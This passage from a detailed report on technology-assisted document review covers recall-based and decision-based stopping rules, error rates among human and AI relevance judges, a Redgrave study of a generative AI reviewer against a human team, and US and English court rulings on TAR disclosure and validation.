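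In the simulations on 21 reviews, the test missed its 95% target in 3.3% of cases, within the 5% it allows, and saved an average of 15% of the reading. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records saved 41%, but partly by missing the target. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used a basic model and fairly small collections, the largest with 8,911 records. Larger collections with a reasonable number of relevant records offer more scope for savings.

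They also tried a version without any random reading, which applies the formula to the most recent records in the ranked list as if reviewers had drawn them at random. This saved 17% of the reading and missed the target in only 1% of cases. It is cautious as long as the records the software ranks next are at least as likely to be relevant as the rest. This assumption can fail if the software ranks some relevant records near the bottom, so the version has no firm guarantee. In Yang and colleagues' much larger news collection, it came within about 9 points of a 90% target but required 17 times as much reading as stopping at the ideal point.

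Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test and the simplest rule of thumb, stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records, are both still in use. The browser-based screening tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) lets reviewers choose either one.

### Why repeated tests mislead

A team that retests its recall after each failure has several chances to pass by luck. Suppose 0.5% of the null set is relevant and a team will stop if a random sample of 300 documents contains no relevant ones. The first sample has a 22% chance of passing. If it fails, the team adds it to the training data, resumes the review and later draws a new sample. If the model still can't find the missing documents, the elusion rate hardly changes, and the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 72%. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol, which allows repeated validation, is vulnerable to the same problem, although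 it does not rely on the recall estimate alone.

Repeated checks against a single sample can also cause bias. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, illustrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and a team that wants 50% recall. The team sets aside a random sample of ten documents and stops as soon as it has come across five of them, since estimated recall is then 50%. The average recall at that point is

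½ × 10/11 = 45%

in a large collection, and the team falls short of 50% in 62% of samples. With a sample of 100, average recall rises to 49.5%. The bias in the average is then small, but a team that stops as soon as its estimate reaches the target will still miss the target about half the time.

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by deciding before the review starts how many of the sampled documents the team must find. Their rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB), takes a random sample containing *n* relevant documents and stops the review when the team has found *j* of them. For a target recall *t* and 95% confidence, *j* is the smallest whole number for which

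Σ C(*n*, *x*) × *t*^*x* × (1 − *t*)^(*n* − *x*) ≥ 0.95, summed from *x* = 0 to *j* − 1.

The sum is the probability that fewer than *j* of the sampled documents are among the first share *t* of the relevant documents that the review finds. In that case, the team has to go beyond *t* to find the *j*th. Checking after every document gives the team no extra chances to pass, because the sample and *j* are fixed and the sample does not influence the order of the review. The target method is the special case in which *j* equals *n*.

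Larger samples let the team stop with some of the sampled documents still unfound, which brings recall closer to the target. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the team must find | Average recall when it stops | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
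| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

Reaching 93% recall adds expense that a litigant has no duty to bear, because the last relevant documents are the most expensive to find and the litigant only has to meet its target. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on nine topics in the same news collection, drawing 100 samples of each size. For one difficult topic, with 3% prevalence, the worst sample of size 14 required the team to read 152,324 documents, nearly the whole collection. A sample size of 129 required the least reading in the worst case. For a topic with 0.24% prevalence, the smallest sample was best, because finding each relevant document by random sampling meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the ranked review found everything quickly anyway.

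Small increases in sample size can be counterproductive. With 21 relevant documents in the sample, the team still has to find every one, so it reads more than with 14, but with 22 it can leave one unfound. When the target method requires finding every relevant document in the sample, one wrong decision by a reviewer can also keep the review going long after it should have stopped.

Reviewers apply Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test after each record, but Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally account for this repeated testing. In a million simulated samples for each of six scenarios, the test stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. That is reassuring for practical use, but Lewis and colleagues' rule has the stronger basis because its guarantee follows from the mathematics. Their rule is also easier to combine with commercial software because the team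 can read documents in any order.

These guarantees account only for random sampling error. They assume that the sample's relevance judgments are correct, and they apply only to the collection the sample came from, which excludes any documents that search terms had already removed.

### Predicting the stopping point

Several newer rules try to avoid the extra reading a random sample requires by predicting how many relevant documents remain. Point-process rules, such as Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's, fit a statistical model to how often relevant documents have appeared down the ranking and use it to estimate the total. A rule by Yang and colleagues adds up the software's predicted probabilities of relevance. If 10,000 unread documents each have a 0.5% chance of being relevant, the estimate is 50 relevant documents. In their tests, the estimate of what remained was usually too high for easy topics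 and too low for hard ones. Reviewers therefore read more than necessary on easy topics and stopped too early on hard ones.

*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) presents GRLStop, which trains a neural network to decide when to stop reading. The network learns through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. GRLStop divides each ranked list into 100 batches. After each batch, the network receives the share of relevant documents in the batches read so far, a classifier's predictions for the rest, and the target recall, then either stops or continues.

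During training, the researchers know the batch *T* at which the review reaches its target. Stopping at batch *i* earns a total reward of *i*/*T* if *i* is at most *T*, and (100 − *i*)/(100 − *T*) if *i* is greater. If *T* is 40, stopping at batch 40 earns 1, while stopping at batch 20 or 70 earns 0.5.

With a 90% recall target, GRLStop read only about 6% to 7% of the records in three sets of medical reviews, but it reached the target in 70% to 77% of the reviews. When Bin-Hezam and Stevenson changed the reward to favour recall, it reached the target in 83% to 90% of the reviews and read 13% to 16% of the records.

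Those savings are impressive for a team that can tolerate some failures. However, the success rates describe past reviews, and the next review may not resemble them. A team using the target method knows its risk of failure before it begins, even on an unfamiliar subject.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Two papers from June 2026 drop recall as the goal. The first, *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), applies to reviewers who only want to know whether a diagnostic test is good enough for some purpose. Norman and colleagues had found that pooled estimates often stabilize long before reviewers have found every study, so further reading may not change the answer.

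Fletcher and Stevenson's main rule recalculates the pooled estimate after each relevant study and stops when the 95% confidence interval is entirely above or below a threshold, such as a sensitivity of 75%. A faster rule ignores the interval and stops when every estimate so far has been outside a band around the threshold. The band narrows as studies accumulate. With their settings, its upper edge after one study is 81.25%, so a single study reporting a sensitivity of 85% would end the review.

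They tested both rules on 135 questions from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, each with at least five usable studies. For each question, they checked whether the decision at the stopping point matched the decision based on all the evidence. The results for sensitivity were:

| Rule | Reading saved | Recall | Decisions that matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence interval clear of the threshold | 74% | 42% | 93% |
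| Narrowing band | 93% | 18% | 81% |
| Knee rule, set to stop early | 75% | 91% | 98% |
| Target method with five documents | 33% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The confidence-interval rule reached the right decision in most cases after finding fewer than half the studies, but the knee rule saved as much reading and was right more often. The confidence-interval rule did better on a second measure, the false positive rate, where it saved 85% of the reading with 97% agreement, compared with 75% and 99% for the knee rule. Its clearest advantage is that it continues when the evidence is inconclusive. Judged by how conclusive the full evidence was, it stopped or continued appropriately for sensitivity in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the knee rule.

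Fletcher and Stevenson warn that their rules may work poorly when studies are few or unusual, as in reviews of rare diseases. The confidence-interval rule checks the result after every study without correcting for repeated checks, so an early run of similar results can end a review by chance. The rule also helps only with the question it monitors.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compares the value of reading another document with its cost. Suppose a company must decide whether to apply for a patent, and the wrong decision would leave it $40,000 worse off than the right one. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that an earlier publication invalidates the patent, it would lose an average of $20,000 by deciding now, so knowing the truth would be worth that much. If the next document has a 0.1% chance of settling the matter, reading it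 is worth at most $20, and the company should continue if reading it costs $5.

As the company reads without finding anything, an invalidating publication becomes less likely to exist. When the probability has fallen to 5%, knowing the truth is worth only $2,000. The chance that the next document settles the matter has also fallen, to perhaps 0.01%, so reading it is worth 20 cents and the company should stop. In general, reviewers continue while

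(chance that the next document is informative) × (value of knowing the truth) > (cost of reading it).

The value of knowing the truth is the smaller of two expected losses, one from acting as though the answer is yes and the other from acting as though it is no.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested the rule on 1,000 patents, half of which had invalidating publications in the collection, and on 68 questions about diagnostic tests. With equal losses from either kind of error, one version of the rule stopped the review after an average of 3.3 documents per patent and led to the right decision 92% of the time, compared with 1,621 documents and 99.5% for the knee rule. For the diagnostic tests, the best version stopped after 621 records and led to the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 1,586 records and 98.5% for the knee rule. The new rules did better in both cases when the cost of reading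 was subtracted from the value of the decisions. However, reading the first 100 records did better than the new rules when reviewers needed only weak evidence to adopt a diagnostic test.

These comparisons depend heavily on how much weight is given to the effort of reading. In the patent results, reading 500 documents was assumed to cancel out the whole benefit of a right decision over a wrong one, so the knee rule could not come out ahead. At the $2.10 per document paid in *Lawson*, only about $1,050 would be at stake. For the diagnostic tests, the equivalent was 5,000 records, or about 42 hours at 30 seconds per abstract. A wrong decision about a test that doctors will use on thousands of patients matters far more than a week of screening, and with realistic stakes the same formula would set a much later stopping point. The experiments also used fixed rankings, and the rule needs labelled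 data from earlier searches to estimate how likely the next document is to be useful.

Neither paper tested the approach on legal discovery. It would be harder to apply there because the party reading the documents has little reason to put a high value on evidence that would help its opponent.

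## Errors by the people and models who judge relevance

Stopping rules and validation samples both depend on someone correctly judging which documents are relevant. If those judgments are wrong, the recall figure will usually be wrong too, however large the sample. The Irish insurance case showed that two people can judge the same sample very differently.

The best-known measurement of how much relevance judges disagree comes from the Text Retrieval Conference and used news articles rather than legal documents. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the conference, had three assessors independently judge documents for each of 49 topics, drawing on 14 people in total, most of them former intelligence analysts. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports that the documents two assessors both marked relevant made up only 42%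 to 49% of those that either marked relevant. Voorhees took 65% recall at 65% precision as the practical upper limit for a search system, because people agree only about that well.

These disagreements hardly affected which search systems ranked best. If one assessor is stricter than another, most systems' scores fall together, so their order stays much the same. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with short passages that answer questions. The overlap was only 15%, but the order was again nearly the same apart from a few systems that dropped substantially. A law firm choosing between two TAR products can therefore tolerate a good deal of disagreement, but a party that has agreed to reach 75% recall can't, because its claim depends on the score itself.

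People also disagree with themselves. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, studied Roger Christman, a Virginia state archivist who had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, Christman judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. His two sets of judgments overlapped by 80.6% on which emails the state had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting, 60.2% on which were archival records, and 64.2% on which were restricted. He then made a third judgment, also blind, of the 901 emails on which his first two differed.

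Christman's original review had found about 70% of the archival records, measured against his second set of judgments. When Cormack and Grossman used his third decision to settle conflicts between the first two, the figure rose to 89%.

### Errors in screening abstracts

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews from one US centre, where two people had independently screened each of 139,467 records. A decision counted as an error if it did not match the final list of included studies. The overall error rate was 10.76%, and it ranged from 6% to 21% across clinical areas.

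Most of the errors were wrong acceptances, so the error rate is not the share of studies that screeners miss. The reviews finally included 5.48% of the records, and at least one of the two screeners must have accepted each of those. Wrong rejections therefore made up at most half of 5.48%, or 2.7% of all decisions, which leaves about 8% for wrong acceptances. Many of the wrong acceptances were probably sensible, since a screener who is unsure about an abstract should pass it on for a full reading.

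A useful test of screening software has to count missed studies and wrong acceptances separately. Wang and colleagues suggest that software with an error rate similar to people's may be good enough, but a program that rejected every record would find no relevant studies and still have an error rate of only 5.48% by their measure, about half the human rate.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 people recruited through Cochrane Crowd screened 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. The trial used the reviews' own decisions as the reference standard. Specificity in this table is the share of irrelevant abstracts that screeners correctly rejected.

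| | One screener | Two screeners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 86.6% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 79.2% | 68.7% |

When an abstract went forward if either of two screeners accepted it, the pair missed 2.5% of the relevant studies. A single screener missed 13.4%, so one screener usually caught what the other missed. The pair's figure is not much higher than the 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%) expected if their mistakes were unrelated. With 5,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, two screeners would find about 97 relevant studies instead of 87, but they would also send about 1,530 irrelevant articles for full reading instead of 1,020.

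Other results for single screeners vary widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier survey in which one screener missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0% to 58%). Another analysis found that single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases. In the studies that *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collects, individuals' recall ranged from 47% to 90%, while pairs missed at most about 1%. Training and the difficulty of the topic also affect recall. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026), Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The researchers attributed the misses partly to complicated eligibility criteria and partly to a training module with only five practice records.

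Cochrane prefers two people to screen each abstract but accepts one if a team can't manage two, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2025). Cochrane considers two people essential for full-text screening. Accepting a single abstract screener is hard to reconcile with a 95% recall target. If that person finds 87% of the relevant studies, the review can't reach 95% even if the software ranks every record perfectly.

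These figures may also make pairs of screeners look more accurate than they are. When both screeners wrongly reject a study, the review leaves it out, so Wang and colleagues could not count such errors. Gartlehner and colleagues could not count them either, because their reference standard came from finished reviews.

### When relevant documents are rare

In medical screening, wrongly accepting an article mainly wastes the time someone spends reading it. Wrong acceptances do much more damage when an evaluator uses the same judgments to measure recall. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 documents in a collection are relevant. A judge recognises 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepts only 1% of the others, which would be very good by the standards above. The judge accepts 900 relevant documents and 990 irrelevant ones, so slightly more than half of the accepted documents are irrelevant.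 If only 100 documents were relevant, the judge would accept 90 relevant documents and 999 irrelevant ones.

Now suppose this judge evaluates a search that selected 2,000 documents, including 800 of the 1,000 relevant ones. Its true recall is 80%.

| Documents the judge accepts | Selected by the search | Not selected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Irrelevant | 12 | 978 | 990 |
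| Total | 732 | 1,158 | 1,890 |

Recall appears to be 732 / 1,890, or 39%. Even a perfect search, one that selected the 1,000 relevant documents and nothing else, would score only 900 / 1,890, or 48%. The general formula is

estimated recall = (*t* × *S* + *f* × *W*) / (*t* × *R* + *f* × *I*)

where *t* is the share of relevant documents that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of irrelevant ones. *S* and *W* are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents that the search selected, and *R* and *I* are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents in the whole collection.

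If *f* is zero, *t* cancels out, so a judge who overlooks many relevant documents can still give the right recall. This holds only if the judge overlooks the same share of relevant documents in the selected set and the null set, and readers of an elusion sample may well overlook a larger share in the null set. A judge who recognises 90% of the relevant documents among those selected but only 50% in the null set, and wrongly accepts none, would put recall at 720 / (720 + 100), or 88%.

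An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share relevant = (observed share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, the judge accepts 1.18% of the null set. The correction gives (1.18% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.2%, which correctly implies about 200 missed documents. But small errors in *f* have a large effect on the recall estimate. An evaluator would calculate a recall of 72% if they believed *f* was 0.9%, and 90% if they believed it was 1.1%. To measure *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would have to test the judge on about 38,000 irrelevant documents.

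Something similar happened in the Text Retrieval Conference's 2009 legal exercise. Assessors judged a random sample representing more than 700,000 irrelevant documents, and the ones they wrongly marked as relevant represented several thousand. On four topics, the best teams' estimated recall was below 20% in the draft results. After an expert on each topic reconsidered the documents on which the teams and the assessors disagreed, the estimates rose to about 80%. Landow's lawyers cited the first assessors' average recall, 59.3%, as the figure for manual reviewers. The assessors' average precision was 31.7%, so about two-thirds of the documents they accepted were irrelevant.

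Other researchers blamed the low draft figures on biased assessors. Cormack and Grossman argue that ordinary error rates explain them equally well, and the arithmetic supports this. The 80% figure is less certain. Critics objected that the appeals favoured the teams that took part, one of which included Cormack, and that the experts did not judge blind.

### Blind review, second judges and adjudication

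Blind review, as in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, hides each document's source so that judges are less likely to treat documents differently because of it. This makes *t* more likely to be the same in each group, but a blind judge can still wrongly accept 1% of the irrelevant documents.

A second judge can remove most of those wrong acceptances with little extra reading. In the example above, a second judge with the same error rates rechecks only the 1,890 documents the first judge accepted. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the second accepts 810 of the 900 relevant documents and about 10 of the 990 irrelevant ones. Estimated recall rises from 39% to 79%, close to the true 80%. The improvement is smaller if some irrelevant documents mislead both judges. If the second judge repeated a fifth of the first one's wrong acceptances, estimated recall would rise only to 65%.

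This check counts a document as relevant only if both judges accept it. Medical teams usually keep a record if either screener accepts it, which suits a team that is trying not to lose studies. That rule would measure recall poorly at low prevalence, because it would count as relevant every document that either judge wrongly accepted. In the example, it would give an estimated recall of 28%.

Evaluators can also ask a third person to decide wherever two judges disagree. That means reading every document at least twice, so Cormack and Grossman tested a cheaper version in which the software supplies one of the opinions. A second person rechecks only the high-ranked documents that the reviewer rejected and the low-ranked ones that the reviewer accepted. They simulated this with the assessors from Voorhees's experiment, using one of NIST's three sets of judgments as the reference standard:

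| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents to judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| One person reads what the software ranks highest | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| A second person also settles disagreements with the software | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

On the Virginia emails, the third method raised precision from 83% to 88% and cut the reading by more than half. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. Cormack and Grossman developed the software, but they used a public version with no adjustable settings. The method can't correct a mistake that the reviewer and the software both make.

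In the same simulation, the software showed the reviewer 94% of the relevant documents, but the reviewer rejected so many of them that recall fell to 55%. An elusion test would have missed these rejected documents because it samples only unread ones, which included just 6% of the relevant documents.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison in which a real review team lost documents this way. Robert Keeling and three colleagues used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so reviewers couldn't judge by topic alone.

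A 24-person team reviewed the collection with Relativity's active learning software. A lawyer separately used Relativity's aiR for Review, a generative AI tool that applies written instructions to each document instead of learning from thousands of labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier paper by staff of Relativity and Redgrave Data, compares these instructions to the written protocol that lawyers give human reviewers. A federal court treated aiR as a form of TAR in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026).

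To create the reference standard, an expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing either result. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives these figures:

| | Generative AI | Team with active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Share of rejected documents that were responsive | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

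The team's elusion sample had shown 100% recall, because none of the unread documents in it was responsive. The expert's sample also included documents that team members had read and wrongly rejected. The expert marked 73 of the 1,000 documents as responsive. The team had accepted about 47 of those 73, or 64%, and the AI tool had accepted about 64, or 88%.

All three figures can therefore be correct. The software had shown reviewers nearly all the responsive documents, and the reviewers had rejected about a third of them, or roughly 1,200 in the whole collection. The Redgrave researchers, quoted by ACEDS, explain that wrong rejections also become training data, so they can teach the software to rank similar documents lower. The elusion sample contained no responsive documents, which suggests that this did not keep many others from being reviewed here, though no sample can rule that out.

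The estimates are imprecise because only 73 documents were responsive. The 95% interval is roughly 78% to 93% for the AI tool and 53% to 74% for the team. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the study tested only one team on one difficult question. The team also accepted many documents that the expert rejected, so it may have understood the standard differently.

The time saved depends on whether lawyers read the AI tool's selections before producing them. The tool selected about 22% of the collection, or 9,900 documents, while the team selected about 5,400. Reading all 9,900 at the speed of the reviewers in *Lawson* would take another 380 hours.

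The reference standard also changed during the study. After the blind review, the expert reconsidered 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI tool had accepted, this time after reading the tool's reasoning. He changed ten to responsive. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the expert also moved six more to borderline. If all ten changes were right, the expert had originally found 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, the same as the tool's original score.

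Keeling presents this as evidence that AI can help an expert find overlooked documents. Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, points out that the expert may have been persuaded by incorrect reasoning. Nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had accepted, and no second expert checked the changes. The objection is sound, but the tool would still have higher recall than the team. With the ten documents added, the tool's recall would be 89% and the team's between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the team had accepted.

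Several of those involved had a commercial interest in the result. Relativity sells both products, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* presents the study to potential customers as independent research. Keeling helps run a law firm that advises clients on discovery, and his summary on Relativity's blog does not mention who paid for the work. Cimplifi, which hosted the documents and ran the human review, also sells AI-assisted review. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as neutral and reports that its reviewers did not know they were in a study. That should have kept them from deliberately doing badly, but it doesn't show that they were typical.

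### Models measured against human decisions

Many tests of AI reviewers use ordinary human decisions as the reference standard, which makes high scores hard to interpret. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran the AI reviewer aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. Measured against the original reviewers' decisions, it had 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. If those reviewers made as many mistakes as the team in the Mallinckrodt study, aiR would sometimes have been right when it disagreed with them and wrong when it agreed.

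*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) has the same difficulty. It tested an AI platform called ISLaR on a single literature review of 160 abstracts. Human reviewers accepted 119, with an extra reviewer settling the 22 cases where they disagreed. ISLaR accepted 107 of the 119 (90% recall) and rejected 24 of the other 41 (59% specificity).

ISLaR also accepted 17 abstracts that the human reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had disagreed among themselves about four of these, so some may have been eligible studies that they wrongly excluded. The test could not confirm this because it counted every disagreement with the human decision as an error. An independent expert would have to judge the disputed abstracts blind, along with some on which the reviewers and the software agreed.

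About three-quarters of the abstracts in this test were relevant, far more than in a normal search. If only 50 of 1,000 records were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, ISLaR would accept 45 relevant records and about 394 irrelevant ones, and its precision would fall from 86% to about 10%.

Wang and colleagues propose replacing one of the two human screeners with software, rather than both. How well this works depends on whether the person and the software miss different studies. Suppose the person misses 13% of the relevant studies, the software misses 10%, and the team keeps any record that either accepts. If their misses are independent, the team loses 1.3% of the relevant studies. If the person also misses every study that the software misses, the team loses 10%.

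## What courts accept and what must be disclosed

A party that uses TAR trains the model, judges the documents and usually tests the result itself. The opposing party sees only what it is given. US courts accepted this arrangement within a few years, but they still disagree about how much the party using TAR must disclose about its training and testing.

### How courts came to accept TAR

In *Da Silva Moore* (2012), Peck approved TAR on unusually favourable facts. The Sedona Conference lists five: both sides had agreed to use TAR, although they disagreed about the details; the collection held more than three million documents; TAR was better than reading everything or searching by keyword; the law required costs to be proportionate; and the defendant, MSL, had proposed a transparent process. MSL had offered to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used to start training the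 model, including the irrelevant ones. Peck did not endorse a particular product or procedure, and he did not have to decide whether a party could use TAR over its opponent's objection or without showing its training documents.

A Virginia court answered the first question two months later, when it let Landow Aviation use predictive coding over its opponents' objections. Peck's 2015 opinion in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review a.k.a. Technology Assisted Review (TAR)*, called it settled law that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties might then spend more arguing about TAR than they saved by using it.

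Whether a party had to disclose its training documents was still an open question. One federal judge had given a plaintiff full access to the first training documents, except privileged ones. Another had found no authority for ordering a company to share them, though he suggested that the company reconsider its refusal. Peck did not have to decide the question, because Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed to show each other all the non-privileged documents they used to train and test their models. Each side had five business days to dispute how the other had marked a batch of up to 4,000 documents, and ten for a larger batch. Each side then had to return or destroy the other's irrelevant documents. The agreement required both sides to estimate their recall but set no target.

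In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Judge Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but he refused to force it on the city because a producing party is normally best placed to decide how to search its own files. He added that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable. Most judges have taken the same view, but a court had already ordered Los Angeles to use TAR in *Independent Living Center*, and in *Winfield v. City of New York* another judge ordered New York to use it to speed up a slow production.

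England's High Court first approved predictive coding in February 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*. Both sides had agreed to use it on about three million documents, and the judge, Master Matthews, found nothing in the English rules to prevent it. He based his approval on the circumstances of the case, so he left open what a court should do if one side objected.

### When courts examine the search itself

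Lawyers call a request for information about how an opponent searched "discovery on discovery". Courts usually refuse one unless the requesting party can point to a specific failure. A 2021 Texas ruling, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022), requires either an agreement between the parties or tangible evidence of a material failure. The US Tax Court explained the reasoning in a 2014 decision that Peck cites. A court would not normally tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its paper files, so it shouldn't decide whether people or software do the review either. An opponent with grounds to believe the result was incomplete could later ask for more.

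The plaintiffs in *Winfield* (2017) sued New York City over an affordable housing programme that they said discriminated against minority applicants. They argued that the city had trained its software using the wrong idea of which documents were responsive. The judge examined the process privately and disagreed, but she still ordered the city to give the plaintiffs more information about the training and a sample of 300 non-privileged documents. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that the training was defective before they could see some of the results.

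A court can also require parties to check their searches before anyone has shown a deficiency. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a federal judge in Illinois ordered the parties to sample the documents that their search terms did not retrieve, because he considered this part of a reasonable search.

Schneider (2020) ruled in *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation* that an agreed protocol can override the producing party's usual freedom to choose its method. The plaintiffs alleged that several manufacturers had sold blood pressure drugs contaminated with carcinogens. A protocol the court approved in June 2019 required the parties to discuss any use of TAR "as early as possible", before using it to reduce the number of documents that people would read. Teva, one of the manufacturers, was consulting TAR specialists by November 2019 but did not announce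 until July 2020 that it would use TAR. By then the plaintiffs had spent months negotiating search terms and agreed to narrow them. They objected that they would not have agreed to narrower terms if they had known that people might not read every document the terms retrieved.

By August the two sides had agreed on almost everything, but Teva refused to let the plaintiffs examine 5,000 documents that its software had marked non-responsive, and it did not want the agreement entered as a court order. It said it would read everything by hand instead. It then tested the software without telling the plaintiffs. Its reviewers read a random sample of 15,000 documents that the software had marked non-responsive and found that 109 were responsive, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Teva asked the court to let it leave the rest unread.

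Teva had a reasonable argument about cost. Reading the sample had taken 331 hours, or about three hours for each of the 109 responsive documents in it, and Teva considered almost all of those to be duplicates or only marginally relevant. At the same rates, reading the 260,375 documents still unread from its most important employees would take about 5,700 hours and turn up roughly 1,900 responsive ones. But an elusion rate alone does not establish recall, and the plaintiffs had no way to check Teva's judgments.

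Schneider held that Teva had broken the protocol and that a court order took precedence over Teva's proportionality argument. He did not decide whether the software worked. He refused the plaintiffs' requests for sanctions and a full manual review, and ordered Teva to use the procedure the two sides had nearly settled in August. The closest precedent was *Progressive v. Delaney*, a 2014 Nevada case in which an insurer proposed TAR after it had agreed to search terms and started reading the results. The court ordered the insurer to hand over everything the terms had retrieved, except documents caught by a privilege filter.

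### The Justice Department's model agreement

In merger reviews, the government can set conditions before the search begins. When companies plan a large merger, a US antitrust agency can demand documents from them through a "second request", and they generally can't complete the deal until they have complied and a waiting period has passed. The Department of Justice publishes a model agreement for companies that want to use predictive coding to answer such a request. It leaves the recall figure, margin of error and confidence level blank, for each investigation to fill in, but it is specific about the procedure:

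- The company must not use search terms or manual review to narrow the collection before it runs the software, though it must remove duplicates.
- Lawyers who know the issues, and whom the agreement names, train the model.
- After each round of review, the company reports how many documents are responsive, non-responsive or uncategorised.
- The company hands over everything the model marks responsive, except privileged documents. It can remove others only with the department's written consent.
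- When training is complete, the company draws five random samples from the non-responsive documents. The department chooses one or two and reads them itself, within three business days.

These terms address several weaknesses of an ordinary elusion test. Search terms can't exclude responsive documents before the count begins, and reviewers can't wrongly reject documents that the model accepted. The null set therefore contains nearly everything the company has discarded, and the department decides for itself what is responsive. The choice of five samples adds less protection, because a company willing to tamper with one could tamper with them all.

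The company may have to hand over many irrelevant documents, some of them sensitive. It accepts this because it wants to complete the merger, and this gives the department more leverage than most litigants have. The department warns that predictive coding does not suit every investigation and that the agreement sets no precedent.

### *Insulin Pricing*

Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh had to settle most of the same points between private litigants in *Insulin Pricing*, a group of lawsuits over the cost of insulin. One defendant, Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, planned to use continuous active learning. The plaintiffs wanted a stricter procedure. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* summarises her decisions of April 2025:

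| Issue | Plaintiffs' proposal | Express Scripts' proposal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Use all the reviewers' decisions | Option to use only quality-checked decisions near the end | Use all decisions for most of the review; give notice and discuss any change |
| Stopping point | Pause when batches are 10% responsive or less | Decide as the review progresses | No preset rule |
| Validation | Sample everything subject to TAR | Leave out documents that had been through quality control | Sample everything, as in *Broiler Chicken* |
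| Disclosure | Responsive documents from the samples, and the group each came from | The documents only | The documents only, for now |
| Recall | Target of 70% to 80%, or higher | Aim for 70% or higher, without a binding target | Express Scripts' proposal is sufficient for now |

Singh took account of Grossman's advice against selecting training examples after the first round. Decisions checked by a second person may be more accurate, but the producing party chooses which documents to check and could therefore influence what the model learns.

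The validation ruling matters most because the recall target isn't binding. If Express Scripts had left the quality-checked documents out of the validation sample, its recall estimate would have missed relevant documents that its reviewers had wrongly rejected twice. Singh worried that such an estimate would be opaque and possibly unreliable. If recall turns out to be 65%, a broader sample gives the parties better evidence for discussing the shortfall.

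The disclosure ruling makes that discussion harder. If the plaintiffs receive a responsive document from the sample but don't know which group it came from, they can't tell whether the software ranked it too low or a person read it and rejected it. Reading more documents would help with the first problem, while the second calls for better instructions or different reviewers. Singh thought it was too early to require this information before the review had begun, but she did not rule it out permanently.

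### Two cases against Uber

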